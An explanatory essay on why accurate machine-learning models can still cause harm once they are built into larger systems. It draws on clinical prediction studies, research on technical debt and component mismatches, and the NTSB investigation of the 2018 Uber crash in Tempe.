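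In later lecture slides, Caruana (2022) said the pneumonia model was good for health insurers but needed repair before doctors used it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how many customers will die given the care they normally get, and the model predicts that correctly. The model becomes dangerous when it is used for decisions that change the care. If anyone had deployed it that way, the result would have been an integration failure on the narrow reading of failure.

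The problem is common because medical data reflect doctors' decisions. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Risks of Risk Assessment* that researchers develop most prediction models from records that include patients who had already received the treatment in question. Decisions about testing also affect the data. In the pneumonia data, a missing result for blood urea nitrogen, a test related to kidney function, lowered the predicted risk, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy.

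*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a model bases its prediction entirely on what the clinicians did. In the training data, their action matches the patient's true state 75% of the time, so the model learns to give a probability of 0.75 when they act and 0.25 when they don't. The model is 90% accurate for patients whose clinicians are right 90% of the time, but only 60% accurate for patients whose clinicians are right 60% of the time. Its probabilities are off by 0.15 in both groups, so a hospital that compared only the size of the calibration error would see no difference between them.

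### Cost as a stand-in for need

Unlike the pneumonia network, which was never used in patient care, the commercial model studied in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) was already in use. American health systems used it to choose patients for a programme of extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The study used scores, inputs and health records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for the programme, and the hospital asked doctors to consider it for those who scored above the 55th.

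The model predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among patients with a median score, care went on to cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, with an average of 4.8 chronic conditions compared with 3.8.

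The two findings are consistent because annual costs were about $1,800 lower for Black patients than for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that the reasons include practical barriers, such as transport and work, and mistrust and discrimination in medicine. To estimate the effect on selection, they ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

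They then trained three models of their own on different targets: total cost, avoidable cost and the number of active chronic conditions. Each model also predicted the other two targets reasonably well. But the highest-risk group was 14.1% Black with the total-cost model and 26.7% Black with the chronic-conditions model. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the cost model would have passed a conventional validity check, because cost is easy to measure and the model predicted it reliably.

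Morse reported in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* that Optum, the company behind the algorithm, called the conclusions "misleading", arguing that health systems also use many data other than cost. The objection is that later steps correct the score, but at this hospital they corrected little. The patients who entered the programme were 19.2% Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference well within chance. Choosing the sickest patients at each level of score would have given 26.9%. Other hospitals may have done better, and the study didn't measure what happened to patients who didn't get a place.

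Whether this was an integration failure is debatable. The model made no unusual errors in predicting cost, which it was trained to do. But its stated purpose was to predict health needs, and the developers themselves chose cost as the target, so on the narrow reading the fault lies in the objective. As with the delivery vans, the fault would have been in the integration instead if the developers had sold the model as a forecast of cost and a hospital had used it to rank need.

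Adding data doesn't reliably help when a model predicts a stand-in for the outcome that matters. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show this with courts that use predicted arrests to measure future crime. Suppose two people have the same arrest record, but one lives in a heavily policed area. The one in the heavily policed area probably committed fewer offences, because police there catch a larger share of them. Heavy policing also makes another arrest more likely, so adding the neighbourhood to a model improves its predictions of arrest but can worsen its predictions of crime.

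Their theorem shows that a model predicts the true outcome better without a feature if, with the other features held fixed, that feature tends to rise with the stand-in but fall with the true outcome, or the reverse. This holds at least where the feature's effect on the prediction is linear. Checking how the feature relates to the true outcome requires data on that outcome, which is why Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate criminal behaviour. Such data are sometimes available in health care. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that identified the less biased target in the Obermeyer data from a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the total.

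### Predictions that make themselves true

An accurate model can also do harm that makes it look more accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example. A medical centre wants to give palliative radiotherapy, which has side effects, to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, so it treats only those with the longest survival predicted by a model. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for people with fast-growing tumours, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is withholding it from the patients it would help.

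Suppose that 100 patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60 of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Another 100 patients have fast-growing tumours, and 40 of them survive six months with radiotherapy but only 20 without it. While the centre treats everyone, the model's test score (AUC) is 0.60. When the centre stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours, 20 more people die within six months, and the AUC rises to 0.71 because the gap in survival between the two groups has widened.

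The formal result covers a deliberately simple setting in which the treatment, the outcome and the one feature the model uses each have two possible values. Before deployment, doctors treat everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome exceeds a threshold, so they treat just one of the two groups defined by the feature. The mix of patients stays the same, and both outcomes remain possible in each group.

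Under these conditions, the AUC cannot fall after deployment if treatment makes the predicted outcome at least as likely in both groups. Deployment does harm if the new rule takes treatment away from a group that benefited from it, or gives treatment to a group that is hurt by it. The same model can therefore maintain its AUC and still harm patients. Neither criterion includes the model's accuracy on old data, so a high validation score does not show that deployment will be safe for patients.

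With a few facts about the old policy, one can work backwards from the change in AUC to the effect on patients:

| Whom doctors treat under the new rule | Whom they treated before | AUC rose | AUC fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to do well | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients likely to do well | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients likely to do badly | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
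| Patients likely to do badly | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row. The last row shows the opposite problem. If doctors start giving an effective drug to people at high risk of a heart attack, fewer of them have one, and the model's predictions look worse. A hospital that monitors only accuracy might then withdraw a system that was saving lives.

By contrast, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if deployment did not change treatment, or changed it only where treatment does not affect the outcome. A model that stays calibrated has therefore not changed patients' outcomes. The model in the radiotherapy example would lose calibration, since it predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% of them now survive. In a setting this simple, survival below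 the predicted rate would reveal the harm, but in a real hospital, other changes in care or in the patients could produce the same gap.

These results come from theorems and simulations that involved no patients. In the simulations, harmful models with a rising AUC appeared even without extreme treatment effects, and in some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave to later work features that take many values and treatment policies that already varied between patients before the model was introduced. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) provides some evidence from practice, citing medical research in which self-fulfilling prophecies in resuscitation decisions affected patients' survival.

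Calibration doesn't guarantee that a model's use will help patients, because the people at high risk may not be the ones whom treatment helps, as in the radiotherapy example. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) does restate a proven result that decisions based on a calibrated model are, on average, no worse than treating everyone or no one. If doctors treat patients above a risk threshold, calibration ensures that the average risk in that group exceeds the threshold, which they chose as the point where treatment becomes worthwhile. But the result measures decisions by net benefit, which gives the same credit for every treated patient who would have had the bad outcome, whether or not treatment helps them. The paper also notes that subgroups can still be harmed, and that hospitals can rarely establish the required kind of calibration.

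*2-Step Agent* (2026) models a decision-maker who reasons perfectly from a perfectly calibrated prediction but can still withhold a helpful treatment because of a false belief about what past patients received. In one example, each unit of treatment raises a patient's outcome by one point, and the decision-maker starts out believing roughly that. Past patients received one unit on average, so the model predicts 2 for a patient who would score 1 untreated. The decision-maker wrongly believes that the past average was minus one, on a treatment scale that runs below zero, and therefore concludes that each unit lowers the outcome by a point and decides against treatment. Telling the decision-maker what past patients actually received is enough to reverse the decision.

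van Amsterdam and colleagues object that American and European drug regulators' guidance on monitoring centres on predictive performance. They would prefer a trial that gives some caregivers access to the model at random and withholds it from others, then compares how their patients fare. Such a trial measures all four probabilities together, including what the staff do with a prediction and what their decisions do to patients.

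## How do working components combine into a faulty system?

A randomised trial can show that a warning system harms patients without showing which part the hospital should repair. Each part may pass its own tests. The data feed delivers every number on time, the model ranks patients well, and the software displays a warning whenever a score exceeds the threshold. The fault may then lie in what the makers of one part assumed about another, and often nobody has written that assumption down.

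### Wrong assumptions between teams

Different people usually build and run the parts of a system. *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* (Arpteg, Brinne and colleagues, 2018) describes a gaming company where a small analysis team developed a model to detect credit-card fraud. The team handed its results to another department, which integrated them into the payment system.

Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya (2021), in *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems*, studied what goes wrong in such handovers. Typically a data scientist builds the model, a software engineer integrates it, and operations staff run and monitor the system. Lewis and colleagues define a mismatch as a problem that has a negative consequence and occurs because one of these groups made an incorrect assumption about part of the system. They count a problem as a mismatch only if sharing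 information would have prevented it.

Between November 2019 and July 2020, the researchers interviewed 20 practitioners who had developed or deployed working systems. Two researchers independently judged which passages of each transcript described a mismatch, and a third helped them settle disagreements. They excluded mistakes internal to one group, such as a data scientist's poor choice of model settings, and problems that no exchange of information could solve, such as too little training data. They found 140 mismatches, which they traced to 232 pieces of missing information.

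| What the missing information concerned | Share of the 232 | Most common gap within that group |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model | 36% | Test cases, and specifications (17% each) |
| The computers on which the model runs | 16% | Measurements and logs from the running system (54%) |
| The model's task and purpose | 15% | The organisation's goals (29%) |
| The raw data | 10% | How, when and where someone collected them (48%) |
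| The engineers' development tools | 9% | Programming languages and libraries (45%) |
| The live data | 8% | Statistics to compare with the training data (37%) |
| The training data | 6% | How someone prepared them from the raw data (62%) |

The trained model comes first because it is the main thing data scientists hand over. The figure doesn't show that the models were poor. One engineer could never get a description of the components or a reasonable test to run on them. Other engineers received test data, but it often lacked faulty inputs and didn't allow for the uncertainty in a model's output. Engineers should check that output against an acceptable range instead of an exact value.

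These figures count remembered examples, so they don't measure how many systems contain mismatches. Because of the selection rule, they also can't show that better communication would solve most problems. Lewis and colleagues checked their categories in a survey of 31 people, 15 of whom they had also interviewed. All 31 rated the format and meaning of live data as important or very important to share, yet only three of the interview examples concerned it. They suggest that teams often already know their live data, because the raw data came from the same source. That knowledge can become outdated, as it did for the programmers of the ward's data feed when the laboratory replaced its analyser.

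Training data and live data can also differ when every program runs as intended. One interviewee described prototypes that relied on a long, complicated series of data-preparation steps. After deployment, the data came straight from the sensors, and engineers had to rebuild those steps. Suppose that on the ward, the data scientists' preparation program replaced each missing laboratory result with the patient's previous one, while the live feed sends a zero. If a patient with dangerously high lactate misses one blood test, the model receives a lactate of zero and the score drops.

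Lewis and colleagues propose that teams record such assumptions in files that a program can read. One tool they describe would compare the distributions of live and training data and report a significant difference. On the ward, such a comparison could have caught the lost unit. Each lactate value looked normal by itself, but after the change of analyser the values as a group were about nine times too low.

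Another 14% of the missing information about trained models concerned how to interpret their output. A common misreading treats a score as a probability. Suppose the data scientists trained the ward's model on records in which half of the patients deteriorated, because examples are otherwise scarce, while on the ward only 2% do. If the scores *s* are accurate for the training records, the true probability *p* on the ward follows from

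*p* / (1 − *p*) = *s* / (1 − *s*) × 0.02 / 0.98

A score of 0.5 therefore means a 2% chance of deterioration, and a score of 0.8 means about 7.5%. The chance reaches 50% only at a score of 0.98. The model still ranks patients in the right order, so its AUC is unchanged. But an engineer who sets the threshold at 0.5 to warn about patients who will probably deteriorate has set it at the ward's average risk, and the nurses will get far more warnings than they can answer.

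*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) traces part of this problem to programmers who pass predictions between programs as plain numbers. The paper argues that in a robust system, a prediction would carry information about the model that produced it and about how other programs should use the prediction.

### How a change in one part does harm in another

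Sculley and colleagues wrote from their experience with systems at Google, where they worked. Their title borrows the metaphor of technical debt, which the programmer Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992. It refers to the extra work developers face later when they take shortcuts to work faster now. Sculley and colleagues argue that machine learning adds its own kinds of debt, which are hard to detect because they exist in the system as a whole rather than in any particular piece of code.

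Components are **entangled** when changing one alters how the others behave. A model learns to weigh its inputs together, so a change in one input can alter the best use of all the rest. Sculley and colleagues sum this up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Even fixing a faulty component can cause harm. Suppose the ward's old blood-pressure monitors read ten points too low. A patient whose true pressure is 90 appears in the training data as 80, and the model learns that 80 is dangerous. The hospital then buys accurate monitors, and the next patient with a pressure of 90 is recorded as 90. The model associates that reading with patients who were really at 100, so its score is too low to trigger a warning.

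A related problem, the correction cascade, starts when developers have a model for one task and need one for a slightly different task. They train a small model to correct the first one's output instead of building a new one, and may later add a third to correct the second. Each correction depends on the mistakes of the model before it, so eventually improving any one model makes the whole chain worse.

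**Undeclared consumers** are programs that use a model's output without its makers' knowledge. Suppose the ward's data scientists convert their misleading scores into true probabilities and lower the warning threshold from 0.5 to 0.02, so the nurses see the same warnings as before. But another department has a program that reads the scores from a log file and takes patients off continuous heart monitoring when their score falls below 0.1. On the old scale, 0.1 meant a risk of about 0.2%. A patient who used to score 0.8 now scores 0.075 and loses the monitor, so no alarm will sound if the patient's heart stops. Sculley and colleagues recommend restricting access to a model's output, because engineers under deadline pressure naturally use whatever signal is most convenient.

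**Feedback loops** arise when a system's output influences its later input. In a direct loop, a model affects its own future training data. For example, successful treatment after a warning can look like a false alarm in the ward's records. If the hospital retrains the model on many such records, the model will give similar patients lower scores, and some of them will get no warning or early treatment. One remedy is to keep part of the data free of the model's influence. On a ward this could mean hiding some warnings from the nurses, which would be hard to justify unless it was uncertain whether the warnings helped.

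In a hidden feedback loop, two systems influence each other through the outside world. Sculley and colleagues give the example of two investment companies, each with a model that predicts share prices. If a bug makes one model sell shares, the price falls, and the other may sell in response. The second company can lose money although nothing in its own software has changed, and its engineers may not know that the first company's model exists.

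**Glue code** is the supporting code that moves data into and out of a ready-made package. Sculley and colleagues estimate that a mature system might be at least 95% glue code and at most 5% machine-learning code. A failure at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, began in this kind of supporting software. Computer Weekly explains that Cloudflare uses a model to score requests by whether they seem to come from automated programs, and its customers use the scores to decide which requests to block. The model relies on a file that describes its input features, and Cloudflare refreshes this file every few minutes.

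On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions caused the database to write multiple entries into that file, which doubled in size. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said the file then went out to all the machines in the network, where it exceeded the software's size limit and caused the software to crash (quoted in Willison, 2025). Visitors got error messages instead of web pages. Retraining the model would not have helped, because the cause was a conflict between the size limit and what the database now produced. The failure was obvious, unlike those on the ward, where every program keeps running.

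### What the 2026 studies add

Researchers still report these problems a decade later. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 60 studies and identified 31 types of technical debt. Problems with data appeared in 45% of the studies, glue code in 30%, hidden feedback loops in 15%, undeclared consumers in 10% and entanglement in about 7%. Because these are percentages of papers, they don't show how common the problems are in actual systems. The figure for undeclared consumers would also be low if developers rarely knew they had any.

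*Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026) searched 477 software projects for comments in which programmers admit to a shortcut, such as "HACK: temporary workaround". A third used large language models, a third used older kinds of machine learning, and a third used neither. Such admissions made up 3.95% of comments in the language-model projects and 4.10% in the older machine-learning projects. The language-model projects went a median of 492 days before the first admission, compared with 204 days for the older machine-learning projects.

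Programmers in the language-model projects eventually removed 49.1% of these comments, but only 4.2% of those that were the first in their file. Early shortcuts therefore tend to stay, and later code may come to depend on them. The percentages are rough because the researchers read 377 of the comments their detection program had flagged and judged 166 to be false positives. The method also misses faults that nobody has noticed, such as an unknown program that reads the model's scores, because programmers only write comments about problems they know of.

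Smaller studies reach similar conclusions. For *Investigating Issues that Lead to Code Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Ximenes and Alves (2025) held focus groups in which nine professionals reviewed a list of 34 proposed code problems, kept 30, and considered 24 of them highly relevant. In *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt* (2026), Tukur and colleagues argue that glue code and feedback loops reappear in AI agents as fragile coordination and cascading failures, but their argument is conceptual, with no measurements.

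*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) objects to the "debt" metaphor because it implies that developers could pay off the debt and have a clean system. The paper regards feedback loops and data dependencies as inherent in applied machine learning. If that is right, a feedback loop alone can't show that someone integrated a model wrongly. The integrators' mistake would have to be more specific, such as retraining the ward's model without checking how treatment had changed the records.

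### When a better model makes the system worse

Sculley and colleagues described entanglement from experience. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, expressed part of it mathematically and tested that theory. They represent a system as a directed graph in which each point is a model and each arrow carries one model's output to another as input. The arrows never form a circle, so the theory doesn't cover feedback loops, and it also leaves out thresholds, nurses and anything else that isn't a model.

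Suppose an upstream model *v* feeds a downstream model *w*. Each has a loss ℓ, a measure of how badly it does its own task on a fixed set of test examples. Engineers replace *v* with *v*′, and then retrain the downstream model on the new inputs to get *w*′. The replacement is a self-defeating improvement if

ℓ(*v*′) ≤ ℓ(*v*), but ℓ(*w*′) > ℓ(*w*)

The ward's new blood-pressure monitors caused missed warnings because the model had learned from the old monitors' readings, and retraining it on accurate readings would probably have solved the problem. In a self-defeating improvement, by contrast, the downstream model is worse even after retraining.

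Engineers could in principle avoid this by training all the models together towards the final goal, but Wu and colleagues list reasons why this often isn't possible. An outside company may own one of the models, some models need updates every few hours and others far less often, and one upstream model may feed hundreds or thousands of others.

To explain how a better input can lead to a worse result, they split the downstream loss into parts. Let *L*\* be the lowest loss that anything could achieve on the downstream task. Let *L*(*v*) be the lowest loss that any downstream model could achieve using *v*'s output. Engineers search only a limited family of downstream models, and *L*ₕ(*v*) is the lowest loss within that family. Finally, *L*(*w*) is the loss of the model that training actually produces. Then

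*L*(*w*) − *L*\* = [*L*(*v*) − *L*\*] + [*L*ₕ(*v*) − *L*(*v*)] + [*L*(*w*) − *L*ₕ(*v*)]

The three brackets are the upstream error, the downstream approximation error and the downstream estimation error, where "error" has its machine-learning sense. If an update to *v* worsens performance on the downstream task, at least one of these errors must have increased.

- **Upstream error** grows when the new output contains less of what the downstream task needs. Suppose *v* learns to tell cats from dogs and *w* uses its output to tell breeds of dog apart. An update may improve *v* by making all dogs look alike, which removes the differences that *w* relied on.
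- **Approximation error** grows when the downstream family is too simple to exploit the improvement. In one illustration, *v* places examples as points on a plane and *w* separates two classes with a straight line. The new points are closer to their true positions, but the boundary between the classes is now more curved, and a straight line fits it less well.
- **Estimation error** grows when the downstream model would need more training data to benefit. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has only six training examples. The family contains a good solution before and after the update, but the new one is more complex and harder to find from six examples.

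Another problem arises when *w* takes input from two upstream models, *u* and *v*, because the best choice of *v* then depends on *u*. Wu and colleagues define the upstream compatibility error as the loss from not using the best *v* for *u*. The rest of the upstream error is the loss that would remain even with the best *v*.

In an invented example, improving one model makes the whole system worse. Of 100 patients who will deteriorate, 40 have an infection and 60 have heart failure. Model *u* detects all the infections and none of the heart failures, while model *v* does the opposite. A downstream model warns if either of them raises a flag, so it catches all 100 patients. Engineers then replace *u* with a version that detects all the heart failures and none of the infections. The new version misses 40 patients instead of 60, so it is better when measured alone. But it detects the same patients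 as *v*, so the downstream model now receives the same inputs for the 40 patients with infections as for patients who are well, and retraining it can't help it tell them apart.

Errors that cancel each other out can cause the same trouble. If *u* and *v* make opposite mistakes, *w* can learn to use the pattern, and a new version of *u* that makes no mistakes may remove information that *w* uses. Wu and colleagues admit that their illustrations may seem contrived, but argue that related errors can occur in practice, for example when one model predicts clicks on an advertisement and another predicts purchases, since a purchase can only follow a click.

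### Better depth, fewer cars

Wu and colleagues then looked for the effect in a system that a self-driving car might use. Two side-by-side cameras photograph the same street, and a model estimates the disparity of each point, which is how far the point shifts between the two pictures. A simple program converts the disparities into a three-dimensional cloud of points. Separate models then use the pictures and the cloud to find cars and pedestrians.

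The distance to a point equals a constant divided by its disparity, so the same error in disparity changes the calculated distance much more for distant objects. With a constant of 400, changing the disparity from 40 to 41 moves a point from 10 metres away to about 24 centimetres closer. Changing it from 8 to 9 moves the point from 50 metres to about 44.

The researchers trained the old disparity model to minimise distance error, which gave more weight to faraway points. They trained the new one to minimise disparity error, the measure on which they tested both. The new model's average disparity error was lower, at 1.21 against 1.28. Its error fell from 1.32 to 1.21 within 20 metres, but rose from about 1.1 to 1.20 beyond that.

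They retrained the detectors for each disparity model and repeated the experiment with two detector designs, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet. The table shows average precision for three-dimensional boxes around the objects. This score, which has a maximum of 100, combines the share of objects a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct.

| What the detector looked for | Detector design | Old disparity model | New disparity model |
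|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars | Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians | Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians | Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 |
| Pedestrians, after training only on those within 20 metres | Point-RCNN | 30.53 | 34.20 |
| Pedestrians, after training only on those within 20 metres | Frustum PointNet | 44.10 | 46.14 |

Car detection got slightly worse with both designs. Wu and colleagues think the upstream error grew, because most cars are fairly far away, where the new disparity model is less accurate. The drop is only about one point, and they don't report how much scores vary between training runs. But both designs also lost about a point when they scored the boxes as seen from above.

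The pedestrian result needs a different explanation, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new disparity model is more accurate. Point-RCNN still lost almost seven points. Frustum PointNet stayed level on this score but lost about two points in the view from above. The detectors had trained on pedestrians at every distance, and the new model's 3D points were noisier for distant ones. Wu and colleagues suspected that this noise made it harder for the detectors to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When they retrained the detectors on nearby pedestrians only, the new disparity model gave better results with both.

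This confirms that the detectors could use the better disparities once their training changed. Compared with the original system, Frustum PointNet rose from 43.02 to 46.14, but Point-RCNN, at 34.20, only returned to about its original score. Because the experiment used recorded street scenes, it shows how detection can get worse but not how often that would lead to a collision.

### Correcting one part at a time

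Wu and colleagues could find the cause of the pedestrian result because they had a good guess about where to look. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, developed a more systematic method, which they tried on a system that writes captions for photographs. The system has three parts:

- A detector looks at the photograph and lists words for what it finds, each with a score.
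- A language model, which never sees the photograph, turns the words into 500 possible captions.
- A reranker compares those captions with the photograph and chooses one.

When an image caption mentions something that isn't in the image, it can be hard to tell which component is at fault. In one case, the final caption mentioned a blender that wasn't there. The detector had listed "blender" but given it a low score, the language model had written an unlikely sentence containing the word, and the reranker had chosen that sentence.

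Nushi and colleagues paid online workers to correct each part's output. For example, a worker would look at a photograph and fix the detector's word list. The researchers then ran the rest of the system, unchanged, on the corrected list, and other workers rated the new caption. This let them estimate how much a better detector would help before anyone built one. They used 1,000 photographs, and correcting all three parts cost at most $1,850.

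| What the workers corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| The detector's objects | 69.1% |
| The detector's activities | 57.1% |
| The detector's objects and activities | 68.0% |
| The language model's captions | 59.3% |
| The reranker's choice | 73.6% |
| All three parts | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected improvements to the detector to help most, but correcting the reranker helped more. That doesn't prove that the reranker had the worst fault. Workers who corrected it could see the photograph and choose among ten captions, so they could also avoid many mistakes that came from the detector or the language model. A correction late in the chain can make up for some earlier faults but not all of them, since for 19.2% of the photographs most workers found no suitable caption among the ten.

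Some corrections made captions worse. In a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. After workers fixed the list, the new caption was less accurate than the old one, because the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear with glasses and generated a caption about a person instead. Correcting activities led to phrases such as "A woman holding an office". The overall drop from 57.8% to 57.1% amounts to seven photographs and could be chance, but these examples show how correcting the detector's output can make a caption worse.

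The activity words had been wrong, even though correcting them did not help. Likewise, if a hospital corrected its data feed and saw no benefit, it would be a mistake to conclude that the feed had worked properly before the fix.

### A test for assigning the fault

The same approach extends the test for an integration failure. The investigator still corrects the integration while keeping the model, but also corrects the model while leaving everything else as it was, and compares the results.

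| Does correcting only the model remove the harm? | Does correcting only the integration remove it? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The cause lies in the model. |
| No | Yes | The cause lies in the integration. |
| Yes | Yes | The harm depended on both, and the test can't choose between them. |
| No | No | Correct both together before drawing a conclusion. |

The loss of the measurement unit on the ward is a clear case for fixing the integration, because a more accurate model of the same kind would still have received the wrong number.

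If lost precision is treated as harm, the pedestrian experiment is a case where either of two corrections works. Point-RCNN scored 27.64 with the new disparity model. Returning to the old one raised the score to 34.42, and training the detector only on nearby pedestrians raised it to 34.20. Wu and colleagues attribute the problem to the detector because the new disparity model was more accurate at the relevant distances. That judgement is reasonable, but it depends on what each part was supposed to do, which can't be determined from the scores alone. To find that out in a case of harm, investigators would look at the model's specification.

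The opposite difficulty arises when neither correction helps much on its own. Suppose a model gives low scores to patients who are getting worse, and the warning screen hangs in a corridor where no nurse passes. If the hospital improves only the model, nobody sees the warnings, and if it moves only the screen, there are still no warnings to see. Someone who tried one correction at a time could conclude that neither the model nor the screen's location was at fault.

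Nushi and colleagues therefore recommend testing corrections in combination, because fixing two entangled parts together may help a great deal when fixing either one alone does not. In Frustum PointNet, a mild example, the new disparity model alone raised the original system's pedestrian score by 0.08 points and the new training alone raised it by 1.08, but together they raised it by 3.12. The captioning system showed less of this effect, with separate gains that add up to 27.5 percentage points and a joint gain of 29.1. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because three parts allow seven combinations and ten allow 1,023.

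If correcting both the model and the integration doesn't remove the harm, the cause may be something else, such as a treatment that doesn't work. The result also depends on what counts as a correction. Nushi and colleagues mostly replaced a part's output with human answers, which may be better than the output of any model engineers could build, and they suggest testing partial corrections as well. A supplier could fairly object to being blamed for a harm that only a perfect model would have prevented.

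Researchers in both experiments could also rerun the same examples, which was an advantage. A hospital investigating a death can put the recorded laboratory results through a corrected feed and see whether a warning would have appeared. It can't rerun the patient's care, so it has to estimate whether a nurse would have come and whether treatment would have worked.

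## What did the investigations of driverless-car accidents find?

Investigators of a driverless-car crash can come closer to rerunning events than a hospital can. The car records what its sensors detected, how its software labelled each object and when it planned to brake. Engineers can then test different software or a different braking system on the same scene. Three American investigations published enough of this data to trace how the car's wrong or incomplete picture of the road led to a death or an injury.

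### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road lit by streetlights, where there was no crosswalk. Uber had installed its own automated driving system in the car, a Volvo XC90. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

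The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a US federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data.

Uber's software labelled every object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the object's earlier positions and a goal typical of that label. For example, it normally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of driving along the lane. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", so it treated the object as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions.

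| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Label for the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary and along the left lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
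| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian when the car was about 350 feet away, and the system tracked her until the crash without reporting any sensor or system failure. The wrong labels were model errors, since the software never classified her as a pedestrian. But much of the harm came from the rule that connected the labels to the path prediction. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, which showed that she was moving across the road. Had it kept them, it could have detected that something was approaching the car's lane, even without identifying it.

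That change might not have been enough. When a label lasted long enough for the software to build up a short history of her movements, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a car or a bicycle normally would. Even the right label might not have helped immediately, because Uber had not programmed the software to assume that pedestrians outside a crosswalk intended to cross the road. The software could predict such a crossing only from a person's movements, and only if it had consistently classified that person as a pedestrian.

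After the crash, Uber made the software keep an object's past positions when its label changed, and added crossing the road as a possible goal for pedestrians in any location. Uber then simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted her path and braked in time to avoid her. Because both the labels and the rules for using them had changed, the simulation doesn't show which improvement would have been enough to prevent the crash.

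### A second without braking

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right of the woman. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it predicted that she would be fully in the car's path, and steering around her was no longer possible. This was now an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a faster build-up of braking than the system normally allowed.

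In an emergency, the system suppressed braking for one second because Uber's engineers worried that the car would brake violently for a hazard that wasn't there. The pause gave the software time to verify the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the pause began. The engineers' worry was reasonable. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not report how many of those 25 followed unnecessary braking.

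The system's behavior after the pause is harder to defend. It applied the permitted braking only if that could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, it slowed the car gradually and sounded an alert. It therefore withheld hard braking when a collision was unavoidable and a slower impact was the best remaining outcome. In Tempe, the alert sounded when the car was about 12 feet from the woman, 0.2 seconds before it hit her at 39 mph.

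The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the pause's effect. The car was about 73 feet away when the emergency began. If it had immediately braked at 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit her at about 18 mph. But Uber had also limited the rate at which braking could increase to 5 metres per second squared each second, so the car would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. Under that limit, the impact speed would still have been about 35 mph. With the limit that Uber adopted after the crash, which is four times as high, it would have been about 23 mph. These estimates assume that the brakes respond instantly. They suggest that removing the pause alone would have made little difference, and that the four seconds of changing labels before the pause mattered more.

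The Volvo also had its own system that could detect pedestrians and cyclists, warn the driver and brake automatically, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

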